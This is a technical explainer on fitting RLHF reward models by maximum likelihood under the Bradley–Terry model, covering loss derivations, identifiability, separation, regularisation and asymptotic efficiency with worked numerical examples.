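# Maximum-likelihood estimation of reward models from pairwise preferences: statistical efficiency and computational cost

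## Pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and the fitted reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a good summary, because they can usually still say which of two answers is better. A reward model turns many thousands of these judgements into a training signal. It is a function r(x, y) that assigns a single number to response y for prompt x, fitted so that preferred responses score higher. Developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed judgements the highest probability.

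The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce a supervised model. Second, contractors ranked sampled responses to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the team applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model, called the policy in this step, wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy towards higher-scoring responses. A penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, because optimising a policy too hard against a fitted reward leads it to exploit errors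 in the fit.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers in domains where correctness can be checked. Preference fine-tuning covers qualities that cannot be checked this way, which Lambert describes as largely style and subtle human preferences.

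Reward models are trained on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response a person preferred, but not how strongly. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt together instead.

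People also disagree about which response is better. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on labels from some of them predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The usual approach therefore treats each label as a random outcome whose probability depends on the two responses' rewards, since treating every label as a fact would soon lead to contradictions.

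### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A/(p_A + p_B). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number. Writing each strength as p = e^r removes the restriction, and the probability becomes

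P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap, which equals the log of the odds that A wins. A gap of 0 means A has an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 a 73% chance, a gap of 2 an 88% chance and a gap of 4 a 98% chance.

The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves them unchanged. In RLHF, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt has no effect on the probabilities. The comparisons therefore give no direct evidence on whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another. Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, however, so researchers have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the example answers written by contractors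 scored 0 on average.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations of the formula. One of the simplest starts from the requirement that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Taking logs turns the products into sums, so the log odds for any pair must be a difference of two scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The choice of S-shaped curve matters less. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

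The requirement that odds multiply is still strong, because it places every response to a prompt on a single scale. No set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

Chess players each play many games, so the Bradley–Terry model can give each player a separate parameter. But a language model's response to a prompt may appear in only a handful of comparisons, and the policy will go on to write responses that no labeler has seen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward modelling replaces the separate scores with one shared function of prompt and response. This function can score new text, but its accuracy on unseen responses depends on how well it generalises.

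### The log loss and its linear form

Suppose there are n comparisons. If the labels are independent given the responses, the probability of seeing all of them together is the product of n Bradley–Terry probabilities. (For comparisons cut out of one ranking, independence is already doubtful.) Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) is the parameter value that makes the sum smallest:

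loss = −Σ log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the rejected response).

This is the log loss, which some papers write equivalently with each term as log(1 + e^(−gap)). A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum when the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, log 2 (about 0.69) when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 lower. For large errors, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gap. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because the parameters that maximise the average probability of the labels generally don't maximise the average log probability.

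In practice, r is a trained language model with an added linear layer, the reward head. The head takes the vector that the network computes at the last token of the response and turns it into one number.

Most of the theory works with a simpler object. Let φ(x, y) be a vector of d known features of a prompt and response, and let the reward be linear in them, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), so that the d numbers in θ are all there is to estimate. For a comparison between A and B, define the feature difference

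z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B).

The reward gap is then θ·z, and A wins with probability σ(θ·z). Any feature that takes the same value for both responses, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out of z, so the comparison gives no information about its weight. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for the rest, z has a single +1 and a single −1, and the model reduces to the classical chess model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this linear setting and bound the sizes of θ and the features, which also bounds the reward gap.

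Now code the label as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and call it y, as the literature does (from here on the letter does not stand for a response). The loss on one comparison is

−y log σ(θ·z) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·z)).

This is ordinary logistic regression with z as the input and no intercept. The derivative of σ is σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), and with it most of the terms cancel. The gradient with respect to θ is

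(σ(θ·z) − y)z,

the predicted probability minus what happened, times the feature difference. A confident and correct prediction barely moves θ, while a confident and wrong one moves it by almost the whole of z. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

σ′(θ·z)zzᵀ.

Nearly all the theory relies on two properties of this matrix. First, it has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is global, though whether a finite minimum exists depends on the data. Second, it has curvature only along z, so a single comparison gives information about the reward gap between its two responses and none about changes in θ that leave that gap the same. The amount of information depends on σ′, which is 0.25 when the two responses are evenly matched and below 0.02 at a gap of 4. The label does not appear in the Hessian, so one can compute the curvature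 at a given θ before collecting any labels.

All of this requires the features to stay fixed. For a language model, that means freezing the network and training only the last layer, the reward head. Zhu and colleagues say this in a footnote, adding that InstructGPT's features can change during reward training but that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis.

According to Lambert, laboratories normally fine-tune the language model instead of freezing it, most often starting from the supervised model produced in the previous step. *CRISP* (2026), for example, builds its reward models from two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and updates the whole network along with the head. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the head, because retraining a full reward model during reinforcement learning would take too much computation. *Reusing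 Embeddings* (2025) argues for doing reward-model research on stored network outputs, which needs no GPUs, but it acknowledges that full fine-tuning has been widely successful and that cheaper computing may make its position obsolete.

The difference shows up in the calculus. Let g be the reward gap as a function of all the network's parameters. The gradient keeps its form, (σ(g) − y)∇g. The Hessian gains a term:

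σ′(g)∇g∇gᵀ + (σ(g) − y)∇²g.

In the linear model the second term is zero. In a deep network it can have negative eigenvalues, so the loss may not be convex. The feature differences also change during training, so the data do not cover a fixed set of directions. Theorems about the linear model describe fitting a reward head on a frozen network. They are only an approximation for the reward models that laboratories train in practice, and whether the approximation is close needs to be checked.

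### A worked example

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and suppose that 100 people each compare them once. A wins 73 times. With a single pair there is a single unknown, the gap g, and the loss is

−73 log σ(g) − 27 log σ(−g).

Its derivative is 100σ(g) − 73, the sum of 100 terms of the form "prediction minus label". Setting this to zero gives σ(g) = 0.73, and hence

g = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99.

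The fitted model reproduces the observed share of wins. Rewards of 0.99 for A and 0 for B fit the data, and so do 5.99 and 5.

Newton's method finds this answer using the first and second derivatives of the loss. At g = 0 these are 50 − 73 = −23 and 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the first step moves g to 23/25 = 0.92. A second step reaches 0.993, and the exact answer is 0.995. There the average loss is 0.58 per comparison, against 0.69 for a model that treats every comparison as a coin toss. No value of g gives a lower loss, because 27 people preferred B. A log loss well above zero therefore does not indicate a bad reward model when the labelers disagree.

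The 100 labels do not determine θ uniquely. If the reward is linear in two features and z = (1, 2) for this pair, every θ satisfying θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0.99 maximizes the likelihood. One solution puts all the weight on the first feature, and another puts it all on the second. Both give the same preference probability for A and B but can give different probabilities for another pair, and only comparisons with a different z can distinguish them. The estimate of 0.99 also has a standard error because the sample is finite.

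The model also predicts the outcomes of comparisons that nobody has made. If B also beats a third response C in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.99, and the model gives A an 88% chance of beating C. This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply.

### Accuracy, policy and computation

Claims that maximum likelihood is "optimal" or "efficient" for reward models can be answers to three different questions.

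Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the linear model with bounded rewards, the typical error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), up to a constant. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller. A large bound may reflect a loose proof more than a poor estimator, as Zhu and colleagues suspect of their own bound for rankings of several responses.

Suboptimality measures how much expected true reward is lost by using the learned policy in place of the best one. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible responses in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons there are. Their accuracy result covers the same estimator used in this example.

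The MLE depends on all the comparisons, so an exact refit has to process the old ones again whenever new labels arrive. To avoid this repeated computation, *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces maximum likelihood with online mirror descent, which updates on each comparison only once.

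## Why maximum likelihood is the default, and when the estimate exists

Developers fit reward models by maximum likelihood largely because it is convenient. Every machine-learning library includes the loss, which is convex when the reward is linear, works with small batches of data, and does not require several people to judge the same pair. Some of these advantages hold better than others when the reward is a neural network.

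### The practical case

The loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, applied to the reward gap. In Lambert's example code, it takes one line once the model has scored both responses, and he says most of the difficulty lies in loading the data and spreading the work over many machines. That line would be the same for any model that produced the two scores, so the loss is just as easy to implement for neural networks.

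With a linear reward, the loss is convex in the parameters, so two teams that minimise it on the same data must arrive at the same reward gaps for the compared pairs, provided a minimum exists. Fine-tuning the whole network removes that guarantee because the loss, though still convex in the gaps, is no longer convex in the parameters. Two runs that differ only in the order of the data can then end in different reward models.

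Maximum likelihood works with minibatch training because the loss is a sum over comparisons. The average gradient on a random batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average gradient on the whole dataset, whatever network produced the scores. Some alternatives lack this property, such as the spectral methods that Fang and colleagues describe. These methods build a random walk that moves from each item towards the items that beat it, and take the scores from the walk's long-run distribution. They need a fixed list of items that recur across comparisons, but a language model's responses rarely recur.

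The last advantage, that maximum likelihood can use pairs judged only once, is the most fragile. If many people judge a pair, the log odds of the win share estimate the reward gap directly, but if only one person does, the share is 0 or 1 and the log odds are infinite. Maximum likelihood avoids this by pooling all the comparisons to estimate the same θ, so thousands of pairs judged once each can determine a few hundred weights. A neural network can also train on pairs judged once, but it pools them only to the extent that limited capacity or training time keeps it from fitting each pair separately.

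The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap), is also convex for linear rewards, runs on minibatches and needs no repeated comparisons. Maximum likelihood, which minimizes the log loss, differs in what it recovers from unlimited data. If A beats B with probability p, the expected log loss is lowest where σ(gap) = p, so the fitted gap gives the probability that A wins. The expected hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1 whether A wins 51% of the time or 99%. Minimizing the log loss therefore estimates the strength of a preference as well as its direction, and that remains true for a network flexible enough to represent the true gaps. People's choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, however. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, recommends the model for its simple loss and calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

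### How InstructGPT trained its reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

The team's method of training on rankings has been widely copied. When a contractor ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. If a program shuffles all the comparisons in the dataset, one full pass over the data (an epoch) updates the model on each response eight times, which is close to training on the same text for eight epochs. The team instead scored the nine responses once, computed all 36 differences between their scores and made a single update. By their count, this cut the forward passes for the ranking from 36 to 9, and it improved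 both accuracy and log loss on held-out data.

The loss also averages over the comparisons within each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses counts as much as a ranking of four. Each comparison from the longer ranking has weight 1/36 and each from the shorter one has weight 1/6, whereas the plain log loss weights them equally. This makes the estimator a weighted version of the MLE, slightly different from the MLE itself. According to Zhu and colleagues, splitting rankings into pairs also reduces statistical efficiency somewhat.

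Two more choices affect the size of the fitted gaps. The labelling interface encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but the team dropped the ties before training. Those ties would have pulled the two scores together, since a tie is evidence that the gap is small. The team also trained for a single epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but a second or third epoch soon made the validation loss clearly worse.

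### What developers use now

More than three years later, the method had changed little. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model that adds a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The team trained it to maximise the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of human preferences for one epoch, in batches of 256, and found that longer training gave worse results. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which studies how much weight to give each training example, uses the same loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default for pairwise preference data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most common reward-model objective.

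Developers do adjust the plain loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset paper that also trains reward models, uses a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss for each comparison by the strength of the annotator's preference. It uses this loss because earlier work had found it better than both the plain loss and a version with a margin, which encourages a larger gap where the preference was stronger. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3, where, Lambert reports, the benefit had shrunk with scale. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the plain loss had the highest average benchmark score of the variants tested, at 93.8, but a temperature-adjusted version scored 93.7, which leaves little reason to prefer either. No variant has replaced the plain loss as the default, though the evidence that it is better than similar losses is also weak.

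Generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it, are a larger departure. The HelpSteer3-Preference team built one alongside its conventional models and trained it by reinforcement learning. Their attempt failed when they started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they switched to a model already trained to reason before answering. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that generative models still tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) nevertheless treats them as an established category, comparing open models under the headings Bradley–Terry models, language models acting as judges, and generative reward models.

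Classification-based reward models are trained without pairs. An outcome reward model learns from single answers labelled correct or incorrect, and usually predicts at every token whether the answer will be correct. Lambert calls this a relatively niche area. These models also use a binary cross-entropy loss, so they are also fitted by maximum likelihood, but they estimate the probability that an answer is correct. If developers instead pair each correct answer with an incorrect one and train on the difference in scores, they are fitting a Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over scores and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case.

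The Bradley–Terry loss is still the norm for models that learn a single score from preference pairs, but such models are no longer the only source of rewards. The evidence for this comes from textbooks and published recipes, which may not represent what companies do in private.

### Which rewards the comparisons can determine

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different probabilities for the data. Fang and colleagues define identifiability relative to the comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins each pair of items that someone has compared. If the graph is connected and each item has its own score, requiring the scores to sum to zero makes them identifiable. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece needs its own constraint.

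In RLHF the graph has at least one piece per prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. Even when all prompts share one reward function, the network's initial weights and architecture, rather than the labels, determine how high one prompt's rewards are relative to another's. InstructGPT's adjustment subtracts the same constant from every reward, so these differences remain. They do not affect which response scores highest for a given prompt.

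For linear rewards, the comparisons determine θ only if the feature differences span all d dimensions. To make θ identifiable, Zhu and colleagues require its coordinates to sum to zero and its length to be at most B. The zero-sum constraint removes the common shift in the chess model, but with general features it cannot make up for directions missing from the data.

Identifiability depends on which pairs were compared. It does not guarantee that the likelihood has a maximum, because that also depends on who won.

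### Ford's condition

At the maximum of the likelihood in the chess model, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number, because the gradient, predicted probability minus outcome, is zero there. A player who won all ten games would therefore need ten expected wins, which is impossible with a finite score because σ never reaches 1.

Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite MLE exists and is unique, up to the choice of zero point, exactly when, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

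Both halves of the proof are short. Suppose a split fails, so that no item in the lower group ever beat one in the upper group. Add a constant c to every score in the upper group. Gaps within each group stay the same, and every gap between the groups moves in favour of the side that won. The loss falls as c grows and never stops falling. (If no games took place between the groups, the loss stays constant, and the problem is one of identifiability.)

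Now suppose no split fails, and the scores keep moving in a direction that changes at least one gap. Some item outside the group whose scores rise fastest has beaten an item in that group. The model's probability for that result falls toward zero, so the loss rises to infinity. Because this happens in every such direction and the loss is convex, it reaches its minimum at finite scores. The gaps at the minimum are unique because the loss is strictly convex in them.

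A small example with no finite estimate has three responses and two labels: A beats B once, and B beats C once. If a is the gap between A and B and b is the gap between B and C, the likelihood is σ(a)σ(b). It equals 0.25 when both gaps are 0, 0.53 when both are 1, 0.78 when both are 2 and 0.99 when both are 5. It approaches 1 as the gaps grow but never reaches it, so no finite pair of gaps maximizes it. Ford's condition fails because nothing has beaten A.

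One more label can move the estimate from infinite score gaps to gaps of zero. If C now beats A, the three results form a cycle and every split has wins in both directions. By symmetry, the MLE then gives all three responses the same score.

### Separable data

The counterpart for linear rewards is separation. Let z be the winner's features minus the loser's, so a prediction is correct when θ·z > 0. The data are separable if some θ gives θ·z ≥ 0 for every comparison and θ·z > 0 for at least one. Moving the parameters further in the direction of that θ always lowers the loss on some comparisons and raises it on none, so the loss is not minimized at any finite parameter value. If the data are not separable, a finite minimizer exists.

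Ford's condition is the special case where each item has its own feature. Let θ be 1 for the items in the upper group and 0 for the rest. Then θ·z is 1 when an upper item beats a lower one, 0 when both items come from the same group, and −1 when a lower item beats an upper one. A split with wins in only one direction therefore gives a separating θ.

A single feature can cause separation. If length is a feature and the longer response won every comparison, the weight on length grows without limit. Having too many features can also cause separation. When there are no more comparisons than features and the z vectors are linearly independent, some θ satisfies θ·z = 10 for every comparison, whatever the labels were.

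Separation should be uncommon for a reward head on a frozen network when the dataset is large. If the labels were coin tosses and the z vectors were in general position, the probability of separation would be exactly one half at n = 2d and would drop quickly as n grew. With 4,000 features, n = 2d is 8,000 comparisons, and the final Skywork-Reward dataset had 80,000. Real labels are more predictable than coin tosses, so separation can persist to larger n, but disagreement among labelers makes it less likely.

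### Why large networks have no finite optimum

Fine-tuning the whole network can involve far more parameters than comparisons. Skywork-Reward's larger model has 27 billion parameters for those 80,000 comparisons. If the network can score the preferred response higher in every training pair, it has no finite MLE. Once it does, multiplying the weights of the reward head by 10 multiplies every gap between the two scores by 10 and lowers every term in the loss. Repeating this brings the loss as close to zero as one likes.

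The usual data make such an ordering possible. If each prompt has two responses and one label, no label contradicts another. Longer rankings do not help, because a strict ranking by one person contains no cycles and its top response has beaten all the others, so each of InstructGPT's rankings, taken alone, fails Ford's condition. A linear model with few features still runs into contradictions between prompts, because the same θ has to fit them all. A sufficiently flexible network can fit each exception using some detail of the text.

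Contradictory labels on the same pair would keep the estimated reward gap finite. With a 73-to-27 split, the best gap is 0.99 for any network. Using each pair only once makes data collection cheap, but it also leaves the gap without a finite estimate.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that the MLE can also predict new comparisons badly. In its three-item example, the third item is sampled so rarely that, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, it appears in only one comparison. Fully minimising the training loss then sends the estimated reward gap for that pair to infinity, and the expected loss on new data can be arbitrarily large. For instance, if the true chance of winning is 73% and the fitted gap is 10, the expected loss on a new comparison of that pair is 2.70, compared with 0.58 for the correct gap and 0.69 for predicting 50%. The paper also proves that the MLE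 converges to the true rewards when the distribution of comparisons stays fixed as n grows, so the failure arises when some items make up a shrinking share of the comparisons as the dataset grows.

### What fixes the answer in practice

Something other than the likelihood then has to determine the size of the gaps. One option is ridge regularisation, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of squared parameters to the loss. Fang and colleagues note that this gives a unique solution whatever the outcomes. It is equivalent to putting a Gaussian prior on the parameters and choosing their most probable value given the data. A second option is to bound the parameters, as Zhu and colleagues do. A continuous loss always has a minimum on a closed, bounded set, but with separable data that minimum lies on the boundary. A third option is to stop training early.

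When A beats B and B beats C, the scores depend heavily on these choices. By symmetry, all three remedies give scores of t for A, 0 for B and −t for C. Ridge regularisation gives the t that solves σ(−t) = λt. A bound B on the length of the score vector gives t = B/√2. Gradient descent from zero with very small steps gives the t that solves e^t + t = T + 1, where T is the learning rate times the number of steps.

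| Remedy | Setting | Gap between A and B | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Ridge | λ = 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| Ridge | λ = 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| Bounded length | B = 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Bounded length | B = 5 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Early stopping | T = 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Early stopping | T = 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Early stopping | T = 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

Every row comes from the same two labels, which determine the order of the responses. The analyst's setting determines whether A's advantage over B is moderate or overwhelming. Under early stopping, each tenfold increase in training eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap, so it grows slowly but never converges.

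For language models, early stopping probably has a much larger regularising effect than weight decay. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses AdamW, an optimiser with built-in weight decay, which shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. At that report's learning rate of 0.000002, a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only 0.02% over 1,000 steps. Lambert describes stopping after one epoch as the most common practice, adopted to avoid overfitting.

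Theorems about the MLE describe an exact minimiser of the loss, usually over a bounded set that contains the true parameters. A network trained for one epoch rarely reaches that minimiser, so its reward gaps depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the starting weights as well as on the labels. This affects the policy, because reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Doubling every reward gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving that penalty.

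## Asymptotic efficiency and the conditions it needs

When the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite, classical statistical theory gives its typical error in a large sample. Under four conditions, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. This is a strong form of optimality because it covers the constant factor in the variance as well as the rate at which the variance shrinks. Preference data often violate at least one of the conditions.

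### The information in one comparison

Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log loss at the true parameter. If the loss curves sharply, it rises quickly as θ moves away from the truth, so the data can rule out nearby values. For one comparison the curvature is σ′(θ·z)zzᵀ, and σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If p is the true probability that A wins, the information is therefore

p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

At the true θ, the covariance matrix of the gradient equals the curvature, p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The gradient there is (p − y)z, and because y equals 1 with probability p, p − y has mean zero and variance p(1 − p). The curvature and the gradient covariance agree whenever the likelihood matches the process that generated the data, but they can differ otherwise, for example when rankings are split into pairs.

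Information from independent comparisons adds up. In the example where 73 of 100 people preferred A, the gap is the only unknown, so z is 1. Each comparison carries 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 units of information, and the hundred together carry 19.7.

The Cramér–Rao bound turns information into a limit on accuracy. Let T be an unbiased estimator of the gap g, meaning that its average over repeated datasets equals g whatever g is. Differentiating that equality with respect to g shows that the covariance between T and the derivative of the log-likelihood is exactly 1. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of the derivative is the information. Hence

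variance of T ≥ 1 / information.

With several parameters, the inverse of the information matrix replaces 1/information. For the hundred comparisons, the bound on the standard deviation is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23.

This bound applies only to unbiased estimators, and no unbiased estimator of the gap exists. The expected value of any estimator computed from 100 labels is a polynomial in p, but the gap, log(p/(1 − p)), is not. The MLE has no mean, because there is a tiny chance that all 100 people choose the same response, which makes the estimate infinite. The case for maximum likelihood therefore rests on a large-sample version of the bound.

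### The limit law

At the MLE the gradient of the total loss is zero. Expanding it around the true θ gives, approximately,

estimate − θ ≈ M⁻¹ Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ,

where M is the total information, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ. The sum on the right has many independent terms that average zero, so it is close to normal, and its covariance matrix is M. Multiplying by M⁻¹ on both sides leaves M⁻¹. If I is the average information per comparison, so that M = nI, the result is

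√n(estimate − θ) → N(0, I⁻¹).

An estimator with this limiting variance is asymptotically efficient, because no regular estimator can have a smaller one. An estimator is regular if the limiting distribution of its error stays the same when the true parameter shifts by an amount of order 1/√n. This excludes, for example, an estimator that reports a gap of exactly 0 whenever the fitted gap is close to 0. Such an estimator is very accurate when the true gap is 0 but inaccurate when the true gap is slightly different.

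Other estimators can be efficient too. One Newton step from any starting estimate whose error is of order 1/√n usually produces an efficient estimator, and Fang and colleagues describe a two-step spectral method that matches the MLE.

For the 73-of-100 example, the standard error is about 0.23 and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.55 to 1.44, which corresponds to a probability between 63% and 81% that A wins. Halving the standard error would take 400 comparisons of this pair, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 51,000. The limit law is already a good approximation at n = 100. The MLE overstates the gap on average, but only by about 0.012, a twentieth of the standard error.

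With more than one feature, the information matrix M also shows which combinations of weights the data cannot determine. If z = (1, 2) for the only pair compared, as in the earlier example, M has no inverse and neither weight has a finite standard error. Adding 100 comparisons of an evenly matched pair with z = (1, 0) gives standard errors of 0.20 for θ₁ and 0.15 for θ₂. The standard error of the fitted gap for any pair is √(zᵀM⁻¹z), so a pair with z = (0, 4) has a standard error of 0.60 although nobody has compared it.

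### The true model and the interior parameter

The efficiency claim requires that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some θ, that this θ lies inside the set the analyst searches, that the number of parameters d stays fixed as n grows, and that the labels are independent given the responses. If the model is wrong, the estimator usually still converges, but to a different target and with a different variance.

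The condition on the search set matters because theorists often bound the parameters. Suppose the bound limits gaps to 1 and the true gap is exactly 1. In about half of all datasets the unrestricted estimate would exceed 1, and the bounded fit returns 1 instead. The error distribution then has a spike at zero and half a bell curve below it. The mean squared error is about half the classical value, but a normal confidence interval has the wrong shape. A bound that leaves some room around the true value has no effect in the limit of large samples.

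When a preference is very lopsided, all 100 people may choose A, and then no finite estimate exists. The chance of this is 16% with a true gap of 4 and about 2 in 100 trillion with a gap of 1. The limit law holds in both cases, but 100 comparisons are far too few for it to describe the estimate when the gap is 4.

### When parameters grow in proportion to the data

In practice, the fixed-dimension assumption matters through the size of d relative to n, since any one dataset has some particular d. d should be small compared with n, and the usual rules of thumb are five or ten observations per parameter.

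Sur and Candès (2018) showed in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that those rules fail badly in logistic regression. They simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, or five observations per parameter. The features were independent normal draws, scaled so that about 95% of the true outcome probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989.

The estimates were systematically too large. Plotted against the true coefficients, the fitted ones scattered around a line of slope 1.499, whereas unbiased estimates would scatter around a line of slope 1. In a reward model, a bias of that size would turn a true reward gap of 1 into a typical fitted gap of 1.5, which raises the predicted preference probability from 73% to 82%.

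The estimates also varied more than the inverse Fisher information predicts. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, estimates of coefficients whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula. Standard tests wrongly rejected the hypothesis that these coefficients were zero 10.77% of the time at the 5% level and 0.136% of the time at the 0.01% level, the latter nearly fourteen times the nominal rate.

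Ten observations per parameter reduced the problem, but the stretch was still 1.17. Sur and Candès derived equations for the limiting stretch and variance that depend only on d/n and the overall signal strength, and the simulations matched them closely. Both distortions vanish as d/n goes to zero.

The estimates are inflated for the same reason that separation occurs. With many parameters, the fit can use chance patterns in the sample to distinguish winners from losers better than the true θ does, and larger reward gaps then lower the log loss. When the labels carry real signal, separation occurs at a smaller d than the n/2 threshold for coin-toss labels, and the estimates are badly inflated well before that point.

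The MLE is no longer the best choice in this regime, because a simple correction reduces its error. With the limiting values from the paper, the mean squared error of a coefficient is about 29, and dividing every coefficient by 1.499 reduces it to about 10. The divisor depends on the unknown signal strength, which Sur and Candès propose estimating from the data by fitting smaller and smaller subsamples until the MLE no longer exists.

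The theory assumes independent normal features, though simulations with three-valued features modelled on genetic data gave similar results. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) starts from the same failures and covers features with arbitrary covariance. Features from a language model are surely not independent, so the exact numbers may not carry over to reward models.

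How much this matters depends on what the fitted reward is used for. Stretching all the coefficients by the same factor doesn't change which response scores higher, and the noise relative to the stretched coefficients is only about 19% larger than the classical formula predicts. In the simulated setting, the fitted model orders about 82% of new pairs as the true rewards do, compared with 84% if the classical variance had been right. The fitted probabilities are affected much more than the ordering, and the stretch also weakens the penalty in reinforcement learning.

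A reward head with 4,000 features fitted to 80,000 comparisons has d/n = 0.05. If its features behaved like the simulated ones and the signal were equally strong, the stretch would be below 1.17. The classical efficiency theorem does not apply to fine-tuning a whole network, where the likelihood often has no finite maximum.

### When the number of items grows

In the chess model every new player adds a parameter, so d grows there too. Yet the estimated scores can be asymptotically normal with the classical variance. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021) proved this in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* for m items, assuming that each pair has the same small chance of being compared and that the true scores stay within a bounded range.

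Their central result is an approximation for the error in a single item's score:

error ≈ (actual wins − expected wins) / (information in that item's own comparisons).

This would be the error if the opponents' scores were known exactly. An item with 100 comparisons against evenly matched opponents has 25 units of information and a standard error of about 0.2, whether there are 50 items or 50,000. The opponents' scores are also uncertain, but their errors largely average out over many opponents.

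The difference from logistic regression with 800 features is the number of comparisons per parameter. Sur and Candès hold it fixed at five or ten, while Gao and colleagues require the average number of opponents per item to grow faster than (log m)^1.5. This threshold rises slowly and is about 28 for m = 10,000 items. An earlier proof required the share of compared pairs to stay well above m^(−1/10), which is 40% of all pairs at 10,000 items.

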